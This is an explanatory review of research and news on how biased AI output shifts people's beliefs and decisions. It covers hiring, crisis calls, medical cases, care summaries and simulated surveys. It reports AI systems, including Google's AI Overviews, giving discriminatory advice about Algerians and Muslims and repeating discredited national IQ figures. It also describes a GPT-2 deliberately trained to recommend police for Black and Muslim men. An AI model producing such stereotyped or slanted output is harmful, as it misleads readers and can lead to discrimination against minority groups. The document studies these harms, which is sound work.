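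Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to identify why attitudes shifted. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to remember. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions, so copying the text can't be the only cause. But because those users chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

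The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. This time, the writing suggestions came from GPT-4. According to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*, the suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Users' opinions shifted towards those positions, while people who wrote without the assistant didn't change theirs.

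### Why warnings may fail

Before the second experiment's writing task, the researchers warned some participants that the assistant was biased. They told others right after the task. Neither approach reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warning to help, because most people in the first experiment hadn't noticed the bias. Most users considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

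A general warning may fail because it doesn't show which sentences are slanted or what they leave out. Someone who knows that an assistant favours fracking still has to work out which arguments against fracking are missing. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion to have any effect. These experiments did not test that, and they covered political questions, not stereotypes about groups.

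### How people learn a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an AI's bias carries over into judgements that people make before they see its answer. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

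The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict the answer, a network can make fewer mistakes by choosing the more common answer more often. To test this, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it chose "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers but switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. Greedy choice, which always picks the most likely next word, amplifies a majority in generated text for much the same reason.

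New participants then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. As they worked with it, they learned its bias toward "more sad", which made up 56.3% of their first answers on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

Other groups of 50 saw answers from people instead, or saw answers with the wrong label:

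| Real source of the answers | Source named to participants | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants gave way to human answers nearly three times as often when the answers were labelled as coming from an AI. This is some of the most direct evidence that people defer to a machine because it is a machine, although the task was judging faces quickly, not reading about a group. The AI's stronger bias also mattered, since participants picked up more bias from its answers even when they thought a person had given them.

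In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate, and the effects were equally large. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, and people who underestimate a biased system's influence have little reason to guard against it.

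### Pictures change some judgements but not others

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that produced White men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of financial managers. They showed participants six faces at a time, a White, Asian and Black man and a White, Asian and Black woman, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

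The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations, and a follow-up experiment replicated the result. Participants knew an AI had made the pictures, but they still seem to have used them as evidence about real financial managers. Campbell and colleagues warned of the same mistake with text.

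In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) found no such effect on a broader stereotype. Their three studies had 1,881 participants. For each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, participants chose prompts from a menu and saw four Stable Diffusion pictures. The researchers controlled how many of the pictures showed women. Participants then took a test of how quickly they linked men, rather than women, with brilliance.

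Pictures that followed the stereotype didn't strengthen this link compared with pictures of books, phones and other objects. Showing equal numbers of men and women had no effect either. Only pictures that consistently went against the stereotype weakened the link, and the second study replicated this result.

Sim and colleagues point out that the link was already strong in people who saw only objects, so a few more stereotypical pictures may have added little. The two teams also measured different things. Glickman and Sharot asked about the occupation in the pictures, whereas Sim and colleagues tested an association with genius, which the pictures did not depict. People may change their guess about who works in a job without becoming more prejudiced in general.

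Pictures that went against the stereotype were the only remedy that worked, but fewer than 5% of participants in the third study preferred them. Most wanted pictures that matched the real share of women in each job or were more evenly balanced.

### Instructions and descriptions in an emergency

A biased belief can lead to discrimination when someone acts on it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight invented calls to a crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose to send either medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

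The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants decided alone. Others received advice from either an unbiased version of GPT-2 or one trained to recommend calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. This training took only 2,000 short example sentences.

The advice was either an instruction to call for police or medical help or only a flag on some calls for a risk of violence. The table shows the odds of a police call for each group divided by the odds for the comparison group, so 1 means equal treatment.

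| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: African American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the figures for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. If participants called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African American men in the same situation. Medical experience did not clearly protect the clinicians from the influence of biased instructions.

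Biased flags caused no detectable disparity, mostly because participants didn't act on them. People without medical training were not significantly more likely to call the police when they saw a flag, even from the unbiased model. Softer wording can therefore also make people less likely to follow good advice. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but ignored the biased model's, perhaps because it raised so many.

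The benefit of the softer wording is also clearer in some cases than in others. For clinicians' decisions about African American men, the margins of error overlap (1.06 to 2.25 with instructions, 0.76 to 1.65 with flags), so much of the apparent difference could be chance. For other participants' decisions about Muslim men, they don't overlap. The researchers also caution that openly stating a man's race or religion may have put participants on their guard and hidden a bias they already had.

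A chatbot's account of what Marlanders are like may influence decisions even though it is a description and not an instruction. The texts that Allan and colleagues used were also descriptions, and they strongly influenced participants' choices. A description may be nearly all a reader knows about a stranger, whereas a flag adds one fact to a case the reader already knows something about.

### Following a biased recommendation about whom to interview

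Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard with 528 Americans. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All five were men.

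Participants first chose without advice and then with recommendations from simulated AI systems. For the moderate level of bias, the researchers copied the preferences of three real language models that had ranked such résumés. They also tested the reverse of this bias and extreme versions that recommended only candidates from one racial group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations that favoured White candidates | Share of participants' choices with a White majority |
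|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme, for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme, against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted an extreme one only slightly. The 90% figure can be misread, because anyone picking three of the four qualified candidates has to take two from one group and one from the other, so even a slight preference produces a majority. If 90% of choices have a White majority, White candidates get about 63% of the interviews, compared with 50% under equal treatment.

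The design also made the advice easy to follow, because the four candidates were about equally qualified and participants lost nothing by letting the recommendation break the tie. They might have resisted more if it had favoured a clearly weaker candidate. Wilson and colleagues also discarded about a third of the rounds, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations.

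People followed the advice even when they had a low opinion of it. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, advice with an extreme bias against White candidates cut the probability of a White majority for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points compared with no advice. However, participants gave these opinions at the end, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

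Half the participants took a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status before they saw the résumés. Taking the test first seemed to shift their choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test may have made participants think about race just before they chose, rather than changing how they judge people in a lasting way.

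### Longer periods, weaker bias and whole societies

All these experiments measured beliefs or decisions during the session or straight after it. The writing experiment also recorded opinions weeks in advance, but it had no later follow-up to show whether the change lasted. In an earlier experiment reported by Scientific American, people repeated a fake diagnostic AI's bias after they had stopped using it. But *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in word suggestions, cites research in which examples that contradicted a stereotype changed people's implicit biases only briefly. The effect of biased text could fade just as fast, or it could be renewed each time a reader uses a chatbot.

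Most of the experiments also used a stronger or more consistent bias than people usually encounter. Allan and colleagues' stereotypical advice was slanted for all 24 faces, and Adam and colleagues trained GPT-2 to be biased. Of the experiments on longer texts, only Shu and colleagues' tested a model's default output, and its effect was among the smallest. Real models can still strongly influence a narrow choice, as the moderate bias in the hiring experiment shows.

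Repeated exposure may make up for a weaker bias. In the task with moving dots, the biased algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average, and participants' own estimates rose by about 2 points over 30 trials. In a longer version with five blocks of trials, their estimates rose by 5 points on average and were still increasing. Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators held more sexist views, but sexist people may use them more.

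The effect on society also depends on how many people read biased text and what they would have read otherwise. Suppose managers would normally interview 40% of qualified Marlander applicants, and reading a biased description lowers this to 30%. If one manager in 20 reads such a description, the national rate falls only to 39.5%. If those managers would otherwise have read a newspaper article with the same stereotype that was just as persuasive, the description doesn't lower the rate at all.

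A fall of half a percentage point would still mean 500 fewer interviews for every 100,000 applicants. But to have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need records of about 150,000 applications from before the change and another 150,000 from after it. They would also have to rule out every other reason why employers might have interviewed fewer Marlanders in the meantime.

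## What harm has been documented outside experiments?

Journalists and researchers have found biased text in tools that the public, care workers and pollsters can already use. Showing harm also requires evidence that someone relied on the text and that a person was worse off as a result. Outside experiments, there is very little evidence of either.

### Alone with an Italian, alone with an Algerian

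On 23 August 2026, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes* (Saliou, 2026) quotes the AI Overviews that appeared above the links. When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the summary suggested enjoying Italian charm, but also listening to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. When she typed that she was alone with an Algerian, the summary didn't mention charm, and its second sentence already gave the numbers for the police and for emergency text messages, in case she felt in danger.

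Tangermann and Christian published their English-language report on 20 August, after a Reddit user noticed the pattern. Google replied on X the same day that the results "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It can't have been responding to the French video, which appeared on 23 August. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, writes that people had been testing such searches since 23 August, but the Reddit user had noticed the pattern by 20 August.

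In the English tests, a search about being alone with an African produced advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services, while one about a Briton produced a suggestion to make tea. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), search engine researcher Bhaskar Mitra reports getting a warning for "am alone with a muslim" but not for the same words about a Christian or a Hindu. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes a similar contrast between searches about a Muslim and an Israeli. There were exceptions. According to Hajdari, the answer about a Haitian was that nationality made no difference.

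A few screenshots can't show how large the difference was. Mitra points out that results almost certainly vary with the place, time and user, and that Google may be sampling its answers. Suppose half of all answers contained an emergency number, whatever the nationality. A pair of searches would then show the number for the Algerian but not for the Italian 25% of the time, and people would post that pair. Ten searches for each nationality would be much better evidence. If nationality made no difference, the chance of the number appearing in all ten answers about the Algerian and none about the Italian would be below one in a million.

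The French news sites Next and Numerama repeated the test. Saliou reports that Next tried it on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities it tested over several African ones, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded to the statement alone, while the other two gave comparable answers only when asked a direct question. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* that when Numerama tested several models and origins, the nationality in the prompt could also set off an alarmed answer.

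These results make it unlikely that the comedian's two searches were flukes. But both sites published within two days of her video, so these were quick newsroom checks. They also centred on one odd sentence, so they provide little evidence of how the models describe Algerians elsewhere.

### What went wrong, and whether Google fixed it

Google said the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call 911* (Drecksler, 2026). That can explain why safety advice appeared at all, but not why the Briton got tea, since that search also contained "alone".

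According to the same report, a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning after Google had corrected the nationality searches. A fuller explanation may therefore be that the warning was the default, which appeared when the model had no friendly cliché to use instead, such as British tea or Italian charm. Groups that people rarely write about fondly would then get the warning more often, even if the model did not associate them with danger. That would still be a bias, and it wouldn't explain Next's result for Roma people.

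The problem can also lie in the web pages that an AI Overview summarises. In July 2026, users complained that Google gave different answers when asked if it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a Black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) quotes Google's reply, which attributed the answer to particular web pages. If that is right, better training data would not have prevented the answer.

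Google seems to have corrected the nationality searches in stages. Drecksler writes that the results became neutral after Futurism, which published the English report, contacted Google. That first correction did not cover the French version, unless the comedian made her video some days before she posted it. By 26 August, according to Hajdari, HuffPost was getting generic replies or requests for more context.

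The content of the summaries is not in doubt, and any user could have seen them, but it's much less clear that anyone relied on them. Many of the people who typed the phrase in late August were testing Google, and none of these reports identifies anyone who called the police because of an answer. The text can still demean an Algerian who reads it. It could also plausibly lead to a needless police call, since biased instructions had that effect in Adam and colleagues' crisis hotline experiment.

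### National IQ figures

In October 2024, AI search tools presented discredited national IQ figures as facts. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched Google for the average IQ of several countries while investigating a race science company. Google's AI Overview gave 75.2 for Kenya.

Mind Matters explains that Hermansson recognised the figures at once because they came from the dataset he was trying to debunk. The dataset's author, Richard Lynn, spent two decades as president of the Pioneer Fund, which financed race science. *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024), an investigation by Wired magazine, confirmed Hermansson's results and found that Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot also drew on Lynn's work.

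This case fits Campbell and colleagues' warning more closely than the advice about Algerians does, because a figure with a decimal point looks like a measurement and most readers don't know the dataset well enough to recognise it as Hermansson did. The tools accurately copied a bad source. Critics of the dataset have pointed out that some of its national averages rest on tiny or unrepresentative samples. The estimate for Angola, for example, came from 19 people.

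Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'* quotes Google's defence that AI Overviews aim to link to high-quality content, but that there may be little of it for some searches. This is a fair description of the web, since people who believe in national IQ rankings have more reason to publish them than others have to publish alternatives. But a shortage of good sources is a reason for AI Overviews not to give a national IQ figure at all.

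Rebecca Sear, who studies human behaviour and evolution, told Wired that uncritical use of Lynn's figures spreads disinformation and helps the political project of scientific racism. Far-right groups used his work before chatbots existed, so it would be hard to tell how much harm AI search added. The investigation documented what the tools displayed, while Sear warned of harm that could follow.

Under pressure from scientists, the publisher Elsevier said in December 2024 that it was reviewing papers in its journals that had used the dataset. A spokesperson later said the review was "nearing completion", according to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database linking IQ and nationality*. But retractions might not stop chatbots from repeating the figures. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a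 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether claims from retracted papers were true. Almost two thirds of the time, it answered that they were likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research. It called a claim false in only 1% of cases.

### Invented patients

Medical teachers can use a chatbot to write practice cases, which teach students what a typical patient looks like. Travis Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 for this use in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health. They repeatedly asked it for cases of 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and gender with estimates of who has each condition in the United States.

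The clearest distortion was for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. About 97% of the patients GPT-4 generated with it were Black. Black Americans get sarcoidosis more often than white Americans, but not often enough to justify that figure. If they made up 13% of the population and had three times everyone else's rate, they would account for about 31% of patients. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in conditions stereotypically associated with them, such as tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

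The researchers also gave GPT-4 existing teaching cases and changed only the patient's race or gender. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI scans, about 9% less often for Black patients than for white ones. This is closer to allocative harm than a skewed set of practice cases, because a doctor who followed the advice would order fewer scans for Black patients. But the patients were fictional, and no doctor acted on the recommendations. When the study appeared, hospitals had begun testing GPT-4 for clinical paperwork, which is a different task from deciding who needs a scan.

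Newer models have not removed the problem, since o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also got the racial mix of their invented patients wrong.

### Summaries of care records

For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics used real case notes on 617 older people from an English local authority. He made a second version of each text with the gender reversed, so that "Mr Smith" became "Mrs Smith". Several models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person. Since the notes in a pair differed only in gender, a consistent difference between the summaries must come from how the model treats gender.

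Google's Gemma showed the largest gender differences. Its summaries of men's notes mentioned physical and mental health problems more often and more directly than its summaries of women's notes, and more often used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". In one pair of summaries, Gemma described a man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. It described a woman with otherwise identical notes as independent despite her limitations and able to look after herself. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on the same records, so developers can avoid this bias.

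Councils give care to people who need it, so a woman may not get help with washing or meals if Gemma's summary makes her sound capable. A test that counted flattering words would have missed this and shown the summaries favouring women. The error is also hard to notice, because each summary reads well on its own and a social worker sees only one of the pair.

English councils already use AI tools to shorten social workers' paperwork, but they often don't disclose which model a tool uses. Rickman tested the first generation of Gemma, which Google has since replaced, and did not measure care decisions. His results show a bias in summaries of real records that could plausibly affect care, but they don't identify any woman who received less care. Researchers with access to the tools councils use could run the same test and check whether the summaries changed how many hours of care people received.

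### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies survey a chatbot instead of people, asking it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 40-year-old Black woman from Ohio. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested this practice in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). They compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities based on traits such as race, gender, age and disability.

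The researchers use *misportrayal* to mean that a model's answers sound more like outsiders imagining a group than like its members. To measure it, they asked members of a group to answer as themselves and outsiders to answer as they imagined a member would. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' answers. The training text is the likely cause. People seldom state their identity when they write about ordinary matters, so a phrase such as "a blind person" occurs mostly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors. Deas and colleagues found a similar problem in text that imitated Black Americans' speech.

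*Flattening* means that the answers vary less than real members' answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute both problems to how models are trained. Earlier results, including those of Jang and colleagues, suggest that post-training and sampling contribute more to flattening than the basic training objective.

Both problems are easy to overlook in a table of survey results. Suppose 60% of Marlanders support a new school and 40% oppose it, but a model playing a Marlander always supports it. A thousand simulated interviews would show 100% support. Even if the answers varied, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, because it treats the answers as coming from a thousand different people. That margin would measure only how precisely the researcher had estimated the model's pattern of answers. A council that relied on the survey would not learn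 that some Marlanders object.

### The case for simulation

Supporters argue that simulation is cheap and fast, lets researchers test questions before paying for a real survey, and spares people from distressing material. Some results are impressive. In *Out of One, Many*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short backstories built from real American voters' survey answers and asked how each person would vote. Its answers correlated with the voters' reported choices at between 0.90 and 0.94 for three presidential elections. However, the backstories included party loyalty, which makes an American's vote fairly easy to guess.

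In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The model did as well on experiments that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so it can't have simply memorised the results.

The best evidence on individuals comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a model the transcripts, and had it predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The model was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. When it received only demographic details, the figure was 71%. The interviews also reduced the differences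 in accuracy between racial and political groups.

These results support simulations that start from extensive information about real individuals, or that predict average effects, much more than they support asking a model what a Marlander thinks. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT could come close to Americans' average feelings towards various groups, but its answers varied too little and often got the relationships between people's traits and opinions wrong. The results also changed when they ran the same prompt again three months later.

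Companies already sell simulated survey panels, but there is no well-documented case of a group losing a service or a product because a simulated survey misrepresented it. The people being simulated would usually have no way of knowing that the survey took place. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that simulation can be worthwhile, for example as a supplement to real participants. They found that using names typical of a group worked better than explicit labels, and that a higher temperature increased variety, but neither measure removed the problem.

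### Complaints and court cases

Very few legal cases trace a loss to generated text, and the clearest ones are not about discrimination. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. He had relied on the answer when he bought his tickets and had a record of it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the error. In June 2026, NDTV's *Google Ai Overview* page reported that a German court had held Google responsible for errors in AI Overviews, in a case about summaries that allegedly linked two publishers to scams.

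Another case failed partly because the reader did not believe the text. ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, noting that Walters had suffered no actual damage and that OpenAI had warned users ChatGPT could be wrong.

The most relevant legal complaints involving a minority concern Grok, the chatbot built into X. In November 2025, it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Two French human rights organisations, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, filed complaints, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. The posts are a serious representational harm, but the complaints did not depend on showing that a particular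 person had lost a job or money.

In the best-known American lawsuit over AI and hiring, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on grounds including race and age, after more than 100 rejections. In 2025, a judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. But the case concerns software that screens or ranks applicants, and Mobley does not need to show that anyone read a stereotype in generated text. So far, the evidence that people follow biased hiring recommendations comes from experiments.

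Biased outputs can be much easier to document than the people they harm. In its study of generated stories, Giskard (2026) classed 118 of 1,580 associations as harmful without having to show that a reader had acted on one. A rejected applicant, who gets the same letter as everyone else, would have to learn that the employer consulted a chatbot, obtain its answer, and show that the answer affected the decision. Asking the chatbot again might not produce the same answer. Defamation law offers little help either, because it generally protects identifiable people and companies, and a stereotype about Algerians doesn't identify anyone. The scarcity of cases is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

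## If a stereotype matches real statistics, is repeating it discrimination?

Some generalisations about groups are true. Women live longer than men on average, and Black Americans get sarcoidosis more often than white Americans. A chatbot that reports such a fact accurately doesn't obviously wrong anyone. But suppose 60% of working Marlanders have farm jobs, and a manager hiring a bookkeeper ranks a Marlander applicant last for that reason. In many countries she would be breaking the law, even though her statistic is correct.

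### The case for accuracy

People need true information about groups, even when it is unwelcome. A doctor who doesn't know that a disease is more common in one group may miss it, and a campaigner for equal pay needs to know how large the pay gap is. Anyone who corrects a model's output also has to decide what it should show instead. In the invented country, a developer who thinks 20% is too few women among the model's fictional managers could aim for 30%, the true figure, or 50%. Choosing 50% expresses an ideal that users may not share or even know about.

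In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) call a system's output *descriptively accurate* if it shows things as they are and *normatively correct* if it shows them as they ought to be. They imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur a photograph of a robbery, so the police couldn't use the photograph to identify the robber. A language model that never reproduced a sexist pattern could hide evidence of sexism in the same way.

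Another example comes from the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If an image search for "CEO" shows a much larger share of women, users may not realise how few CEOs are women.

Deery and Bailey argue that removing a bias can withhold useful information, but keeping it can spread the bias. They usually prefer to correct a system's outputs rather than the underlying model, and how much to correct depends on the task. Live captions must reproduce a politician's sexist remark word for word so that viewers can hold him to account. There is no such reason for a chatbot to repeat the remark when someone asks it how obedient a wife should be.

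Correcting biased output sacrifices truth only when the output is biased because it is accurate. Deery and Bailey doubt that image search is accurate enough for this dilemma to apply, partly because skilled users can manipulate the results.

### Accurate about language or about the world?

Deery and Bailey mostly discuss accuracy about how people use language, which can differ from accuracy about the world because of reporting bias. In one of their examples, Google Translate correctly turned "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". When it translated the result back into English, it called the brother "she". That matches a real pattern in English, where "she" occurs near "nurse" more often than "he" does, but it is wrong about John's brother.

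In the invented country, fairness and accuracy therefore conflict much less. Raising women's share of fictional managers from 20% to 30% makes the stories both less biased and more accurate. The two aims conflict only above 30%, a share that some safety-trained models exceed.

A story also isn't a claim about how common something is. A chatbot that writes a story about a female steelworker has not made a false claim, even if very few steelworkers are women. If a user asks what share of steelworkers are women, the chatbot should give the real figure.

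Better facts won't settle every dispute about whether a model is fair, because people can agree on every statistic and still define fairness differently. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe bias and fairness as "essentially contested concepts" with several, sometimes conflicting, definitions. For example, one person may think a model's stories should reflect the proportions of men and women in the workforce, while another thinks they should feature men and women equally.

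### What an average says about one applicant

Even a correct average may be weak evidence about a particular person. Suppose 5% of Marlander adults have bookkeeping skills, compared with 10% of other adults. The manager chooses only among applicants, and people with the skills are much more likely to apply. Suppose 40% of skilled adults and 1% of unskilled adults apply, whatever their group.

Out of every 10,000 Marlanders, 500 are skilled, and 200 of them apply. Of the 9,500 without the skills, 95 apply. So 200 of the 295 Marlander applicants, or 68%, are skilled. Out of 10,000 other adults, 400 skilled and 90 unskilled people apply, so 82% of those applicants are skilled.

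The firm then gives a test that 90% of skilled applicants and 10% of unskilled ones pass. Passing multiplies an applicant's odds of being skilled by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

| What the manager knows | Chance that a Marlander is skilled | Chance that another person is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person's group | 5% | 10% |
| The person applied | 68% | 82% |
| The person applied and passed the test | 95% | 98% |

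In the general population, other adults are twice as likely as Marlanders to have the skills. Among people who pass the test, the difference is less than three percentage points. A chatbot's description of a typical Marlander gives the manager the figures in the first row, but her decision depends on those in the last row.

The remaining difference can still cause a lot of harm. If the manager always prefers the candidate who is more likely to be skilled, a Marlander who passes the test will lose to every non-Marlander who passes. The difference could also be larger in practice, for example if the test worked less well for Marlanders. Fully answering the case for accuracy therefore requires showing that the average is a weak guide and giving a moral or legal reason not to use it even when it contains a little information.

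### Sentences without numbers

Chatbots often describe groups without giving figures. "Marlanders pick fruit" is a *generic*, a sentence that attributes a trait to a group without stating how many members have it. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people accept some generics on very little evidence. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although about 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it.

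Leslie argues that people generalise especially quickly when a trait is dangerous. In *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017), she applies this to social groups. A few violent acts can lead people to accept a sentence such as "Muslims are terrorists", even though they would reject a similar generalisation about an equally rare but harmless trait.

People also read more into generic sentences than the evidence supports. Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested this in 2010 with invented animals. They told some participants what share of a species had a trait, and many accepted the generic sentence when the share was 50% or even 30%. Participants who saw only the generic sentence guessed that nearly all the animals had the trait. A writer can therefore base a generic sentence on a minority of a group and lead readers to believe it applies to nearly all of the group.

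Suppose 0.2% of one nationality and 0.1% of another commit a violent crime in a given year. It is true that members of the first group are twice as likely to commit one, but 998 out of 1,000 of them do not. Saying "They are dangerous" omits this fact, as did Google's emergency advice to people who typed that they were alone with an Algerian.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul has questioned whether generics are more harmful than other sentences about groups. Adding a vague word such as "many" would indeed do little to help the manager. She would learn much more from a figure and a comparison with other groups.

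### Patterns that discrimination created

A true pattern can itself result from discrimination. Suppose Marlanders work on farms because the law barred them from most other jobs until a generation ago. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2011) that generic statements about social groups tend to suggest that a trait comes from what the members are like. "Marlanders are farm workers" would then be misleading even if the statistics were accurate, because it makes the result of a law sound like a preference or a talent.

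Belief in the pattern can also keep it going. Suppose training as a bookkeeper costs $10,000, and the job pays $30,000 more than farm work over a typical bookkeeper's career. If a trained Marlander has a 50% chance of being hired, training is worth $15,000 on average, more than it costs. If managers come to think of Marlanders as fruit pickers and the chance falls to 25%, training is worth only $7,500, less than it costs. Fewer Marlanders then train, and the next survey seems to confirm the managers' belief. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that employers' beliefs can sustain themselves this way even when two groups have equal ability.

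Not every group difference has such a history, and no one has measured how much chatbots contribute to cycles like this. When the cause of a difference is known, the argument supports explaining it alongside the figure. Hiding the figure would take away evidence that Marlanders need if they want to challenge their exclusion.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

The manager acts on what she believes. Philosophers disagree about whether she would wrong the applicant merely by believing it.

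The philosopher Rima Basu, whom Deery and Bailey quote, describes a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator that someone is a member of staff. A guest there who assumes that a Black man is a waiter has evidence for this, but the assumption may still be unfair to him. Some philosophers see this as a tragic choice between being unfair and ignoring evidence.

Basu argues elsewhere that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never acts on it. She also defends a form of *moral encroachment*, the view that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. On this view, because the guest risks wronging the man, she needs better evidence than his skin colour, so she doesn't have to choose between morality and the evidence.

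Critics reply that the moral stakes of a belief don't change how well the evidence supports it. Georgi Gardiner argues that when such a belief is unjustified, ordinary standards of evidence can explain why. The guest may have overlooked that the man wears no uniform, for example, or jumped from "he is probably a waiter" to "he is a waiter". David Enoch and Levi Spectre go further and deny that beliefs can wrong people at all.

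The critics explain many everyday cases well, but their explanation works less well when the person has reasoned carefully and the statistic is strong. Basu's view explains why the man might still feel wronged, but it makes what someone may believe depend on more than the evidence.

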